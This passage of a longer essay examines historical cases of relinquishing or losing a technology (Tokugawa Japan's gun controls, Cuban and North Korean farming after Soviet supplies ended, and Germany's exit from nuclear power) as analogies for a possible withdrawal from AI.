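The samurai also kept their guns, and did not come to regard them as unmanly. Between 1608 and 1621, eight schools of marksmanship produced 72 scrolls on the subject. From 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a ritual volley, and lords paraded gunners in their processions. The shogunate's founder, Tokugawa Ieyasu, was famous as a sharpshooter. Warriors turned shooting into a martial art comparable to archery, which helped distinguish their guns from those of farmers, although the weapons were much the same.

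### What happened to the gunsmiths

Perrin's account of gun manufacture is better supported. According to Galindo García, in 1607 the shogunate made Nagahama, near Lake Biwa, the only authorised centre for guns and gunpowder. Smiths there had to report sales to the authorities and were told not to travel to other provinces or share their methods. Many found too little work and switched to making swords or tools, or left. The shogunate then appointed a magistrate to keep the smiths in Nagahama and paid them stipends whether or not they made any guns, so that they wouldn't need to make unauthorised guns for money. By about 1625, four master families and forty ordinary ones worked there on these terms.

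Nagahama's monopoly can't have been complete, because the port city of Sakai, near Osaka, was taking orders for thousands of guns in the 1650s. For Nagahama's output, Galindo García gives 387 guns for 1625 to 1673 and 284 for 1706 to 1714, and describes this as a fall. If these are totals, though, output rose from about 8 guns a year to about 32. They make more sense as yearly figures, in which case output did fall, by about a quarter. Either way, the sum of the two figures isn't Japan's total output, because it leaves out Sakai and three decades at Nagahama. Some writers have nonetheless used it to conclude that Japan made fewer than 700 guns in ninety years.

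Galindo García gives Sakai's output around 1700 as about 500 guns in one passage and fewer than 50 in another. The lower figure is probably a slip. The historian Yutaka Yabuta, who has worked on a huge archive left by one Sakai gunsmithing family, uses a city register covering 1652 to 1694 in *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶* (2023). Yearly orders in the register drop below 500 at the end of that period, though actual output may have differed from orders.

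The first four rows of this table come from Galindo García and the rest from Yabuta:

| Period | Guns at Sakai |
|---|---|
| 1620s | about 290 a year |
| 1653 | 3,883 |
| 1657 | 2,483 |
| 1660s | about 2,500 a year |
| Early 1690s | fewer than 500 orders a year |
| 1708–1742 | mostly repairs, with new guns in only four of the recorded years |
| 1861–1863 | more than 1,500 orders |

In the 1690s Sakai had between 70 and 100 gunsmiths, so 500 orders came to no more than about seven each. Yabuta calls this a miserable slump and says the title of Perrin's book, *Giving Up the Gun*, suits these numbers. By 1715 only about twenty gunsmiths remained.

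But the gunsmiths who remained kept their craft. In the first half of the eighteenth century they lived mainly by repairing guns that lords had stored in their castles since the civil wars. One family of lords sent in 349 guns in four batches between 1710 and 1742. Sakai still had 19 gunsmithing houses in 1842, so about twenty houses had carried on the trade for well over a century. Regular repair work may have preserved their skills by keeping them in practice and giving them finished guns to copy. This may explain how a difficult craft survived with so few learners, which might seem too few under Henrich's model of skill loss.

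The shogunate watched this trade closely. From 1696, Sakai's smiths had to report any order for a large gun at once and smaller ones monthly. In 1743 the shogun's chief official in Osaka heard that a lord had ordered 800 new guns from two of the smiths, and the authorities summoned both men. Yabuta (2024) explains in *宝暦二年「鉄炮御断控」* that the orders turned out to be for 250 repairs. The authorities still demanded a written statement for every later order of fifty guns or more. Yabuta sees the smiths' order books as a system for monitoring the lords, since a lord who wanted to rearm would have to go to a gunsmith first.

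### Suppression or peace

Perrin thought the shogunate had deliberately suppressed gunmaking, and Astroth made a similar case in a 2013 article about its decline. The shogunate had a motive, because many of the lords under it had fought against the Tokugawa and it feared they might do so again. The other explanation for the decline is that the wars ended. After 1615 there was little fighting apart from the Shimabara revolt, and Japan faced no foreign enemy. A matchlock lasts for generations, so lords with full armouries had little reason to buy more.

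The timing suggests that the controls didn't simply suppress the gun trade. They began in 1607, but Sakai's business grew about eightfold between the 1620s and the 1660s. Regulation may even have caused part of this growth. In 1657 the shogunate recognised hunting and crop protection as lawful uses of guns in the Kantō, the region around its capital, Edo. Farmers there could then get guns legally, and the number of registered guns peaked in 1666 and 1667.

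The two steepest falls in production, however, came after laws on village guns. One followed the Kantō rules, which the shogunate tightened in 1661 by limiting ownership to licensed huntsmen. The other came after the shogunate extended such rules to the whole country under Tsunayoshi in the 1680s. Peace alone had not ended demand. Villagers who couldn't get guns lawfully bought "hidden guns" made or resold in secret, and Sakai's smiths had long asked for permission to make guns for farmers and hunters before they got it in 1746.

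Peace explains most of the fall in military orders, and the law explains much of the shortage of guns in the villages. The law also kept any lord from quietly building up an arsenal while the others stayed at peace. Orders climbed steeply after 1820 even though smiths were still reporting them to the authorities, which suggests that military demand mattered most in the long run.

The lack of innovation is easier to explain, because hardly anyone in Japan seems to have had a reason to pay for better guns. The Japanese had known since 1643 about flintlocks, which use a spark from a flint instead of a matchlock's burning cord, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun Yoshimune in 1721. But flintlocks remained gifts and curiosities in Japan. Matchlocks were good enough for farmers to frighten boars, and samurai spent their money on decoration. Japanese armies also had no war to prepare for,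 while European armies risked losing their next war if their weapons fell behind.

### Rearmament

This changed when foreign ships began to appear. From the late eighteenth century, Russian expansion in the north made the shogunate worry about its coasts. It sent a gunnery expert to the island of Ezo in 1808 and again in 1809 to help defend it against Russia, according to the Edo-Tokyo Museum's *Materials of Inoue Kanryūzaemon Family, Vassal of Shogunate*. At the Sakai workshop whose archive survives, yearly orders rose from around 50 in the 1750s to more than 100 in 1824 and more than 250 in 1839. Yabuta attributes the rise to the Russian threat and an earlier government campaign to encourage martial training. Japan was therefore rearming well before Perry arrived, though still with matchlocks.

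The Takashima family, hereditary town officials in Nagasaki, had access to the Dutch trading post there, the only European one in the country. They combined an existing Japanese school of gunnery with Dutch weapons and translated Dutch manuals, as Kaji describes in *高島流砲術の形成過程における長崎オランダ商館の役割と貢献*. Their methods spread after Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42. Japanese gunners, who had trained as individual sharpshooters, began learning to fight in ranks alongside cavalry and artillery.

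In 1853 Perry's squadron sailed into Edo Bay and surveyed it without permission. According to *嘉永六年の江戸湾巡見* (Asai 2011), officials toured the bay's defences that summer and returned with plans for batteries built in the sea and a fleet of warships. In 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 guns at an armoury in Edo.

The shogunate had about 8,000 muskets of this kind by 1861, the historian Toru Hoya reports in a University of Tokyo lecture. Gunnery instructors produced them under contract, copying an 1845 Dutch musket called the Gewehr. Most of the Gewehrs in Japan were made there. Japan could hardly have managed this in six years if it had forgotten how to make gun barrels. Centuries of repair work, farm guns and ceremonial shooting had helped preserve the skill, although nobody had kept them up for this purpose.

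But the Gewehr was already out of date. Western armies were changing to rifles, which have spiral grooves inside the barrel that spin the bullet and keep it on course. Hoya cites a British test in which twenty men fired ten shots each at a large target. At 100 yards, 74.5% of shots from smooth-bored muskets hit the target, compared with 94.5% from rifles. At 400 yards, 4.5% of musket shots and 52.5% of rifle shots hit. In 1865 the lord of Satsuma, a powerful southern domain, watched a matchlock master and his best pupils compete with an eleven-year-old boy who had an American breech-loading rifle. At 200 yards the experts mostly missed, and their few hits barely marked the metal target, while the boy's bullets sank halfway into it.

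In 1861 the shogunate planned to make 2,000 copies of an American muzzle-loading rifle. But Japanese workshops couldn't make breech-loaders, which a soldier loads from the back without exposing himself to fire, or match the newest Western cannon of wrought iron and steel. The Japanese had to import these weapons, and buyers of breech-loaders also had to keep importing ammunition. Satsuma alone bought about 6,600 guns from foreign merchants in Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868, though most were apparently older muzzle-loading rifles.

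So the surviving craft brought Japan back to roughly where Europe had been a decade or two earlier, and foreign trade supplied the rest. A society that freezes a technology may be able to restart it from where it stopped, but its rivals will have moved on, and catching up depends on whether they are willing to sell. Japan was lucky that several Western merchants were competing for its business.

The shogunate reorganised its army into rifle units between 1862 and 1867, but it was short of money and had to let the domains arm themselves as well. Satsuma and another domain, Chōshū, led the forces that overthrew it in 1868. Arms controls had protected the Tokugawa from their own lords for two and a half centuries, and the regime fell soon after it gave them up. The new government introduced conscription in 1873, which ended the samurai's role as the country's soldiers.

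### What finally ended the matchlock

Matchlock making, the craft that the Japanese supposedly gave up for the sword, survived all the government's restrictions and died out only when better guns replaced the matchlock. Sakai's gunsmiths prospered until about 1865, when orders collapsed because customers wanted Western guns. The city's last gunsmith, whose family left the archive, went on making guns after 1868, but he also sold gunpowder and brewed soy sauce, according to the City of Sakai's *第2回鉄炮鍛冶屋敷企画展「生誕200周年記念 井上関右衛門壽次」* (2024). Today swords are still forged, but nobody makes matchlocks in the old way. The smiths kept their methods secret, and researchers still don't understand some of them. Hayashi's *3次元CGによる火縄銃製作の可視化* (2024) reconstructs the process with computer graphics.

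Enomoto traces Japan's near-total ban on guns to the occupation after 1945, when the Allies wanted to disarm a defeated enemy. By March 1946 the police had collected more than 380,000 hunting guns, along with almost 900,000 Japanese swords. The ban did not grow out of the Tokugawa rules, though journalists and campaigners on both sides of the American gun debate often assume it did. In 1872 the Meiji government required licences for military-style firearms in private hands and left hunting guns alone.

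### A freeze that depended on peace

The Tokugawa gave up guns only in part. They limited who could make guns, who could hold them and what people could do with them, while the technology hardly advanced. The closest AI equivalent would be keeping existing systems under licence and building nothing stronger. However, the Tokugawa never seem to have had a policy against developing better guns, and the technology stalled because they had no reason to improve it.

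The case is also weak evidence about whether people can give up something they depend on. Lords could do without new guns because they had old ones and nobody was attacking them. Farmers, whose crops were at risk, kept theirs. Even Tsunayoshi, who restricted hunting and punished cruelty to animals, let farmers keep using guns to scare animals off their fields. The government licensed guns where they were hard to replace, and it never tested whether villages could have coped without them.

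The case does suggest that a government can keep a powerful technology roughly unchanged for a very long time, even with well over 100,000 guns in the country. The Tokugawa had unusual advantages. They could inspect the workshops, they had beaten or intimidated every domestic rival, and they faced no serious foreign rival for about two centuries. They began mass-producing modern muskets within a few years of Perry's arrival. Governments that want to freeze AI have foreign rivals from the start.

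## Cuba and North Korea: farming after Soviet supplies stopped

Cuba and North Korea show better than Japan what happens when people lose something they depend on, because the Tokugawa mostly let farmers keep guns where they needed them. Farming in both countries depended on tractors, fuel and fertiliser that came from the Soviet bloc or required its oil, and both lost most of these supplies in the years around 1990. Neither country chose this, so neither is a case of relinquishment, but they are still useful examples because a whole society rarely loses something so basic before it has a replacement ready. Cubans went hungry and lost weight, while in North Korea hundreds of thousands of people probably died.

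### What Cuba lost

The Soviet collapse and the American embargo together cut Cuba's foreign trade by 80%, according to *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*, a study of allergies in Cuban children. Cuba had been importing about half of its food and much of what it needed to grow the rest. By 1992 its economy was about 35% smaller than in 1989, according to *Cuban epidemic neuropathy* (González-Quevedo, Santiesteban Freixas and Figaredo Curiel, 2026).

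*Population-wide weight loss and regain in relation to diabetes burden* (Franco, Bilal and colleagues, 2013) compared surveys of adults in the Cuban city of Cienfuegos and found that average weight fell by 5.5 kg between 1991 and 1995. Thin people lost weight as well as fat people. An earlier paper from the same group, *Impact of energy intake, physical activity, and population-wide weight loss* (2007), attributes the loss to a 36% fall in average food energy, from 2,899 to 1,863 calories a day, and a rise in the share of physically active adults from 30% to 67%. With little fuel for buses, people walked and cycled, and farms and factories went back to manual labour.

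The poor diet also caused an epidemic of nerve damage, which had harmed the eyesight or limbs of more than 50,000 people by January 1994. González-Quevedo and her co-authors attribute the epidemic mainly to a shortage of B vitamins and other nutrients, which left people more vulnerable to toxins such as those in tobacco and home-made alcohol. The government began handing out vitamin pills in the worst-hit province in March 1993 and nationwide in May, and new cases fell sharply from June.

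Yet Cuba had no mass starvation. The 2007 paper reports a modest rise in deaths among the elderly. Between 1996 and 2002, deaths from diabetes fell by half and deaths from coronary heart disease by a third. Franco and colleagues connect these declines to the weight loss, although their data show only a correlation. Infant mortality fell from about eleven to six per 1,000 births between 1990 and 2000, according to Dunning (2001). These figures all rely on Cuban health statistics, but even large errors in them would be unlikely to hide a famine.

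### How Cuba went back to oxen

When oil deliveries from the Soviet Union faltered, Cuba's Agriculture Ministry stopped using 10,000 tractors on livestock and forestry farms and turned to oxen and horse-drawn carts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cuba Idles Tractors Due to Fuel Shortage*. Sugar cane, the main export crop, was exempt, presumably because Cuba needed the foreign currency. The withdrawal was therefore partial, with the government deciding where the remaining fuel would be most useful.

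Cuba had 500,000 oxen in 1960, but Soviet machinery replaced most of them, and by 1990 there were 163,000. A government breeding and training programme raised the number to 380,000 by the late 1990s. The historian David Edgerton, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The legacy of Fidel Castro* (2007), gives these figures and writes that the oxen replaced 40,000 tractors. That is between five and six extra oxen for each tractor.

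Farmers also had to learn how to drive oxen, and many learned from older farmers, according to Farm Radio International's *Cuba Parks its Tractors and Returns to Oxen*. Someone who had ploughed with oxen at twenty, just before the Soviet tractors arrived, was only about fifty when the tractors stopped. If the Soviet Union had lasted another twenty-five years, most of these older farmers would have been dead or too old to work. Cuba also still had a third of its old herd, whereas the Polar Inuit had to wait for outsiders to bring back the kayak.

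In Cuba's cities, people grew vegetables on vacant land, often in raised beds filled with compost. This saved the fuel needed to truck food in from the countryside. But vegetables contain few calories, so the gardens could do little to replace imported grain and cooking oil. The state had also rationed basic food since the 1960s, selling everyone a fixed amount at low prices. This made it less likely that some people would starve while others ate normally.

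### What brought the recovery

No one seems to have measured how much of Cuba's recovery came from oxen and gardens, and how much from money and trade. The timing suggests that the older methods helped people get through the worst years, while trade and reform did more to restore their diet. Average food energy began to rise in the mid-1990s and didn't return to its earlier level until 2002. By then Cuba had turned mainly to tourism for the foreign currency it needed to pay for imports (Dieci, Llibre-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021, *Cuba's cardiovascular risk factors*). In 1994 it had also opened markets where farmers could sell food privately, which gave them a reason to grow more.

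Cuba then found a new oil supplier in Venezuela, which by about 2009 was sending it nearly 100,000 free barrels a day, according to the television station 6abc. President Raúl Castro was still urging new farmers to forget about tractors and work with oxen. But a fallback needs people to maintain it. Economia Cubana (2009) quotes a claim that the ministry had 265,120 oxen ready to work, and a warning that the plan required better pay for drivers, trainers and blacksmiths. Horseshoes had been in short supply since 1960.

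Cuba's later fuel shortages suggest that oxen can't fully replace tractors. Gulf Today's *Oxen and horses put back to work in Cuba* (2019) reports that in late 2019 the farming town of Los Palacios had 780 pairs of oxen, which a local official called insufficient. In May 2026 the head of the state farming group said that farms were again turning to oxen and windmills. Rice production had fallen to 36% of its 2018 level, according to CiberCuba's *Cuban agriculture goes back to oxen and windmills* (2026). The economist Pedro Monreal considers the present farm crisis worse than that of the 1990s, CubaHeadlines reports. Farms are short of other supplies as well as fuel, so the limits of oxen don't explain the whole fall. But if oxen were a full substitute, a country with this much practice using them should be coping better.

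Cuba has also become less able to protect people from such a crisis. Infant mortality, which fell during the 1990s, has risen from 4.0 to 9.9 per 1,000 births over the past decade (Escobedo, de Armas and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of economic sanctions on child health in Cuba*). This makes it likely that Cuba's health system, as well as its farms, kept deaths low in the 1990s.

### North Korea's harvests

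North Korea's farms were among the heaviest users of fertiliser and machinery in the world. Haggard and Noland (2007), in *Famine in North Korea*, trace the crisis to 1987, when the Soviet Union began to reduce its aid. In 1990 it demanded that North Korea pay world prices in hard currency. In 1991 imports from Russia fell by an amount equal to 40% of North Korea's total imports. China stepped in, and by 1993 it was supplying 77% of North Korea's imported fuel and 68% of its imported food. Then China also began to demand cash, and its grain shipments fell from 740,000 tons in 1993 to 305,000 in 1994.

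In North Korea, a shortage of oil stopped irrigation pumps, left tractors idle and cut fertiliser production, which used petroleum, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *North Korea's 1990s Famine in Historical Perspective*. The country needed about 700,000 tons of fertiliser nutrients a year. Even in 2000, after supplies had partly recovered, it had 210,000 tons, of which it had made only 28,300 itself.

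Estimates of the harvest differ so much that they imply different causes. Haggard and Noland collect them, in millions of tons of grain:

| Source of estimate | 1990 | 1994 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean government | 9.0 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| South Korean government | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| US Department of Agriculture | 5.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The North Korean government's figures are consistent with a natural disaster, because most of the fall in the harvest comes after the great floods of summer 1995. On the other two estimates, which Haggard and Noland find more believable, the harvest had already fallen by about 30% before the floods. In 1991 the government was urging people to eat only two meals a day, which would have been odd if it really had nine million tons of grain. It also had a motive to hide weakness during its nuclear dispute with the United States, and later to exaggerate its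 losses when it wanted aid.

### How many North Koreans died

Nobody could openly count the deaths from North Korea's famine, and early guesses ranged from about 200,000 to more than 3 million. Goodkind and West (2001) tried to narrow this range using measurements of child malnutrition and the pattern of deaths in China's famine of 1958–62. Their preferred estimates were between about 600,000 and 1 million. Haggard and Noland settle on the same range, which is 3% to 5% of the population. They reject the highest figures because these were calculated by applying death rates among refugees, who came mostly from the worst-hit provinces, to the whole country.

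The demographers Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012) later reconstructed the population and got a lower estimate of 240,000 to 420,000 famine deaths. They attribute a total of 600,000 to 850,000 deaths to the country's economic decline between 1993 and 2008, so part of the disagreement is about which deaths count as famine deaths. Even the lowest estimate is about 1% of North Korea's population.

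### Why North Korea fared so much worse

North Korea had worse conditions for farming than Cuba, though it doesn't seem to have lost more of its trade. Its farmland is scarce, its winters are long, and the growing season is especially short in the north-east, where the famine began. Cuban farmers can grow something all year, so North Koreans who lost a harvest had to wait much longer than Cubans for the next one.

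The floods worsened the crisis but weren't its main cause. Haggard and Noland cite a statistical study that found the loss of farm inputs to be the main trigger and the weather at most secondary. They also cite a simulation in which restoring all the flooded land barely increased the food supply. The crisis also caused some of the flood damage, because as yields fell, people cleared hillsides to plant more crops, and the soil washed into the rivers.

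North Korea was also less able to fall back on older farming methods, although the evidence for this is thin. From 1973 the government sent young Communists to the farms to teach approved methods, which weakened farmers' knowledge of traditional techniques and their respect for them. Planners decided how much fertiliser each household should use. The leadership had tied its prestige to particular methods, so a farmer who went back to an older one was implicitly criticising the leader. Nobody can say how many lives better skills would have saved, and even skilled farmers would have had too little land and methods that had never been used to feed so many people.

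Political choices probably mattered more. Haggard and Noland calculate that North Korea had enough grain in every year of the 1990s to meet everyone's minimum needs, if people had shared it equally. Their figures are uncertain and leave out seed, animal feed and spoilage. But the country needed only small additional imports to restore normal diets, and the government used foreign aid to replace some of the food it bought rather than add to it. In 1999 it cut grain purchases to under 200,000 tons while paying for forty fighter jets.

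In North Korea, some places and people got food before others. Between 60% and 70% of the population relied on state rations, and the industrial cities of the north-east had almost no other food. The government seems to have cut grain shipments to that region in 1994. In 1997 and 1998, eastern ports received only 18% of the World Food Programme's aid, although about a third of the population lived in the eastern provinces. The state also cut farmers' rations, and they responded by hiding grain. Refugees mostly said that the cities had suffered more than the countryside, as one would expect if people who grew food could keep some of it.

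Leaders in both countries were slow to hear bad news. North Korean officials faked harvest reports because they were afraid to admit failure. In Cuba, reports linking the nerve disease to hunger apparently didn't reach the country's leaders quickly, and the vice minister whose team wrote them lost his job in April 1993. But Cuba asked for international help with the epidemic within weeks. North Korea didn't openly appeal for food aid until 1995, and a leaked speech attributed to Kim Jong-il suggests he feared an American invasion if the United States learned that his army had no rice.

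Monthly Review's *Industrial Agriculture* disputes the emphasis on politics. It argues that something else must have broken the ration system, since the full crisis came only in the 1990s, and points to North Korea's industrial farming. This explains well why the harvest fell, but not why the government spent scarce money on jets, or why Vietnam did so much better after a similar loss of Soviet trade. Vietnam's exports nearly tripled between 1990 and 1995, while North Korea's fell by more than half.

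Older farming skills, such as working with oxen, helped Cuba survive, but there is no good evidence that they were decisive. Cuba also had a warmer climate than North Korea, a population that was well nourished when Soviet supplies stopped, beaches that tourists would pay to visit, and a government that shared food more evenly. With only two countries, we can't separate the effects of these differences.

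### Why speed matters

Neither country lost everything overnight. Franco and colleagues describe Cuba's decline as slow, and note that people kept going to work and school. But the decline was still too fast for farming to adjust. A calf needs several years before it can plough, so no amount of money or effort in 1991 could have produced a full herd by 1992. Cuba's tractors stopped years before it had enough oxen to replace them.

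With ten years' notice, Cuba could have bred the oxen and trained the drivers while the tractors were still running. It could also have built up tourism and found other suppliers of fuel before it needed them. Cuba could probably have avoided most of the hunger, because people would have given up each tractor only when something else could do its work. Germany's exit from nuclear power is a test of this kind of planned withdrawal.

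Advance warning helps only if the government acts on it. North Korea had about seven years between the first Soviet cuts and the start of the famine, and spent much of that time doing more of what it had done before. A long transition spares people the harm of being unprepared, but they still have to work permanently with a worse tool, because oxen are slower than tractors however carefully a country prepares.

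### Where the comparison with AI fails

Haggard and Noland use 1,600 calories a day as the absolute minimum a person needs, and if a country's people eat much less than that for long, many will die. Most work done with AI has no such minimum. If programmers produce half as much software for three years, their employers may lose a lot of money, but nobody starves. The North Korean death toll therefore can't be used to estimate the harm from giving up AI. It becomes more relevant if AI comes to run things that people need to stay alive, such as hospitals, electricity grids or the food supply, and nobody has kept another way of running them.

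A society that chose to give up AI would also have advantages that Cuba and North Korea lacked. It could decide when and in what order to shut systems down, and it would still have its trading partners. If the withdrawal went badly, it could switch back on any systems it had kept, whereas Cuba could not restore its Soviet supplies.

But rebuilding a workforce could take even longer than rebuilding a herd. An ox is ready for work within a few years, while a specialist doctor needs ten or more years of training from experienced doctors. If hospitals stopped training people to work without AI, withdrawing AI over five years would be too fast for medicine, even if it were slow enough for most office work.

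## Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germany took more than twenty years to replace its nuclear reactors, while Cuba had a few years to replace its tractors. The reactors produced about 30% of Germany's electricity in 2000 and have produced none since 15 April 2023. This is a real case of relinquishment, because a rich democracy passed laws to stop using a working technology that supplied something everyone needs. Germany still had enough electricity, but its coal plants ran more than they would have if the reactors had stayed open, and the extra pollution probably killed thousands of people.

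### Twenty years of moving the end date

German opposition to nuclear power grew out of local protests and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Power companies built no commercial reactors in Germany after 1989, according to Appunn's *Q&A* (2023). A government of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998. It reached an agreement with the power companies in June 2001, which became law in April 2002.

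The law limited how much more electricity each plant could produce, rather than setting closing dates. Each plant's allowance was enough for a working life of about 32 years, and owners could transfer allowances between plants (Federal Office for the Safety of Nuclear Waste Management, BASE, *Operating times and electricity volumes of German nuclear power plants*). Under these rules, the last reactor would have closed in about 2022.

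In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government let Germany's older nuclear plants run eight years longer than planned and the newer ones fourteen. After the Fukushima accident in Japan a few months later, the government cancelled the extension, closed eight reactors and set fixed closing dates for the other nine, the last of them in 2022. This restored roughly the original end date for nuclear power, but nearly half the reactors closed at once instead of one by one.

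The date moved again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Germany lost its Russian gas. The government tested how the grid would cope with the winter and concluded that running the last three reactors slightly longer could help. Parliament let them run until 15 April 2023, three and a half months past their deadline.

### What replaced the reactors

The table shows how Germany produced its electricity at each stage. The shares come from output figures in *Stromerzeugung und -verbrauch in Deutschland* (2026) by BDEW, the energy industry's association. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

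| Year | Nuclear | Renewables | Coal | Gas | Net trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 30% | 7% | 51% | 9% | 3 TWh imported |
| 2010 | 22% | 17% | 42% | 14% | 18 TWh exported |
| 2011 | 18% | 21% | 43% | 14% | 6 TWh exported |
| 2021 | 12% | 41% | 28% | 15% | 20 TWh exported |
| 2022 | 6% | 44% | 32% | 14% | 28 TWh exported |
| 2023 | 1% | 54% | 25% | 15% | 8 TWh imported |
| 2025 | 0% | 58% | 21% | 17% | 18 TWh imported |

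Between 2010 and 2025, Germany's annual nuclear output fell by 141 TWh, while output from renewables rose by 183 TWh. Coal output fell by 159 TWh, so coal didn't replace nuclear power over the full period. Coal did partly replace it in the short run. Coal plants produced 25 TWh more in 2013 than in 2010, although some of the extra power went abroad, as Germany's net exports rose by 16 TWh.

Germany relied less on new construction to replace its last six reactors. From 2021 to 2023, nuclear output fell by 62 TWh and renewable output rose by 35 TWh. Germany covered the rest by using 54 TWh less electricity and switching from exporting to importing, while also burning less coal and gas. A weak economy caused some of the fall in demand. Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* (2024) found that the feared shortages and price rises hadn't appeared after a year, but industry representatives warned that costs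 might rise once the recession ended.

Germany's gas plants produced 89 TWh of electricity in 2010 and 90 TWh in 2021, so gas replaced hardly any of the lost nuclear power. Critics often say that Germany swapped nuclear power for Russian gas. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026), for example, describes a disastrous bet on Russian gas as a backup for wind and solar. Germany did rely heavily on Russian gas, but mostly for heating and industry. The closed reactors would still have saved some gas in 2022, when it was scarce.

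Germany has switched from exporting electricity to importing it, but net imports in 2025 were only about 3% of the electricity it used. *German Public Electricity Generation in 2025* (Fraunhofer ISE, 2026) lists Denmark and France as the largest suppliers, so Germans still use some nuclear power generated abroad. Imports fell that year, partly because cheaper gas made it worthwhile to generate more at home. This suggests that Germany often imports because foreign power is cheaper, and could produce more itself if it had to.

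Germany's remaining coal power is the most awkward fact for supporters of the exit. German reactors produced 141 TWh in 2010, and German coal plants produced 104 TWh in 2025. If Germany had kept its reactors and still built as much wind and solar power, it might have closed nearly all of its coal plants by now. This comparison is rough because some reactors were old and power lines between north and south are limited.

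### What the exit cost

The best-known estimate of the exit's cost comes from the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha. They used machine learning and hourly data on German power plants to estimate how the plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal plants and net imports had filled most of the gap. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the exit cost $12.2 billion a year, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. Of this, $8.7 billion came from air pollution, which they estimated was killing 1,100 more people a year. They added that even the largest estimates of Germany's savings from reduced accident risk and waste disposal were far below $12 billion.

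Dividing the pollution cost by the deaths gives about $8 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the monetary value placed on a life. A later version of the study gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* estimates that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths in total by keeping its reactors, or fewer than 500 a year, which is less than half the figure from Jarvis and his colleagues.

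Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out*, compared Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other European countries with nuclear power, chosen so that its emissions matched Germany's before the exit. For about six years after the exit began, Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose relative to synthetic Germany's. The gap then narrowed and had closed by 2023, which they attribute to the growth of renewables. Renuart and Li (2025), in *Environmental impact of 2011 Germany’s nuclear shutdown*, applied the same method to total emissions and several air pollutants up to 2019 and found a gap that didn't close in that period.

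This method assumes that Germany's exit did not affect the comparison countries. That is doubtful, because European countries trade electricity, and a neighbour may burn more fuel when Germany imports more. They also share a cap on carbon emissions, so extra emissions in Germany should eventually force cuts elsewhere.

The disagreement is mainly about whether the exit caused the growth in renewables. Estimates like that of Jarvis and his colleagues take wind and solar power as given and consider only which other plants would have run. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* (2020) argues that the exit greatly sped up investment in renewables and helped make them cheaper worldwide, and rejects the claim that it raised emissions. This argument has some merit, because the government that negotiated the exit also passed the Renewable Energy Act of 2000, which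 guaranteed payments to producers of wind and solar power. Rainer Baake, who helped design the exit law, told Appunn's news service that the act was meant to stop fossil fuels from filling the gap. But by 2021 wind and solar were cheap, and Germany would have had good reasons to build them anyway. The argument is therefore a much better defense of the 2001 decision than of closing the last six reactors.

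The phase-out seems to have had a fairly small effect on prices at first. *Germany's Nuclear Phase Out* (Kunz and Weigt, 2014) compared forecasts made around 2011 with what happened by 2013 and found modest effects and no major disturbance. The last reactors probably mattered more because they ran during an energy crisis. *Postponing Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Glynos and Scharf, 2024) modelled their short extension into 2023 and found that it lowered average German electricity prices by almost €9 per megawatt-hour. *Power play* (2026), a study of what drives electricity prices in Germany and Italy, concludes that closing the plants in April 2023 may have been counterproductive.

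By contrast, a month after the closures, the vice head of Germany's network regulator called their effect on prices "extremely small", according to Clean Energy Wire's *Nuclear exit without notable effect on German power price in first month*. The two findings can both be true, because prices can fall after a closure due to sunny weather or cheap gas and still be higher than they would have been with the reactors running.

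Jan Emblemsvåg published a much larger estimate in 2024. He calculated that Germany would have saved about €600 billion by keeping its reactors instead of investing in renewables, or €332 billion if it had also built new reactors. Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues reply in *Critical response to the scientific article “What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?”* that he counted most of the spending on renewables twice. He added €309 billion in subsidies to the €387 billion that owners spent on their wind and solar plants, although the subsidies helped pay for those same plants. The critics work at institutes that research renewable energy, but they are right about the double counting. Removing the subsidies from his total almost eliminates the €332 billion saving and cuts the €600 billion saving by about half.

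### Why supporters wanted it anyway

Supporters of the exit were mostly concerned about risk rather than saving money. Baden-Württemberg's environment ministry says in *Nuclear power plants in Baden-Württemberg* that the decisive reason was a reassessment of the risks after Fukushima. Japan was a rich country with competent engineers, so Germans could no longer believe that such accidents happened only in the Soviet Union. Supporters also point out that no insurance would cover an accident on that scale, and that Germany still has no permanent site for its most dangerous waste.

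Comparing average deaths doesn't fully answer the worry about accidents, because a policy that causes more deaths in a typical year can still appeal to people who want above all to avoid a disaster that empties a region. But deaths from coal smoke are nearly certain every year. The exit also removed only part of the danger, because neighbouring countries still run reactors close to the border. Closing the plants stopped them from producing more waste, but the existing waste still had to be dealt with.

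### Why Germany could do it

Germany used nuclear power heavily without depending on it, because electricity works the same for its users whatever the source. A factory that had run on nuclear power could run on wind or coal without new machines, and nobody outside the power industry had to learn anything new. Germany also had spare capacity, since it exported more electricity than it imported in 2010.

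The long timetable helped too. Loiacono and colleagues cite a model by Knopf and others in which closing all the reactors by 2015, instead of around 2022, would have added 64 million tons of carbon dioxide. Most of the harm Loiacono and colleagues found came in the years after Germany closed eight reactors at once, and they think better planning could have reduced it.

Germany also compensated the owners of the nuclear plants. The constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the 2011 phase-out law didn't compensate them properly, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. By then the companies had planned around the exit. When politicians wanted to keep the last reactors running in 2023, the owners refused. Appunn reports that they had ended contracts with suppliers, reassigned staff and run short of fuel, and that they valued the certainty of a fixed end date.

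Public support for the exit didn't last. After Fukushima, 82% of Germans backed it, but shortly before the final closures, about two thirds opposed them. The governing parties still agreed on the exit, and after twenty years of preparation, stopping it would have taken a large effort. A withdrawal can become locked in and continue after the conditions that produced it have gone.

### Could Germany go back?

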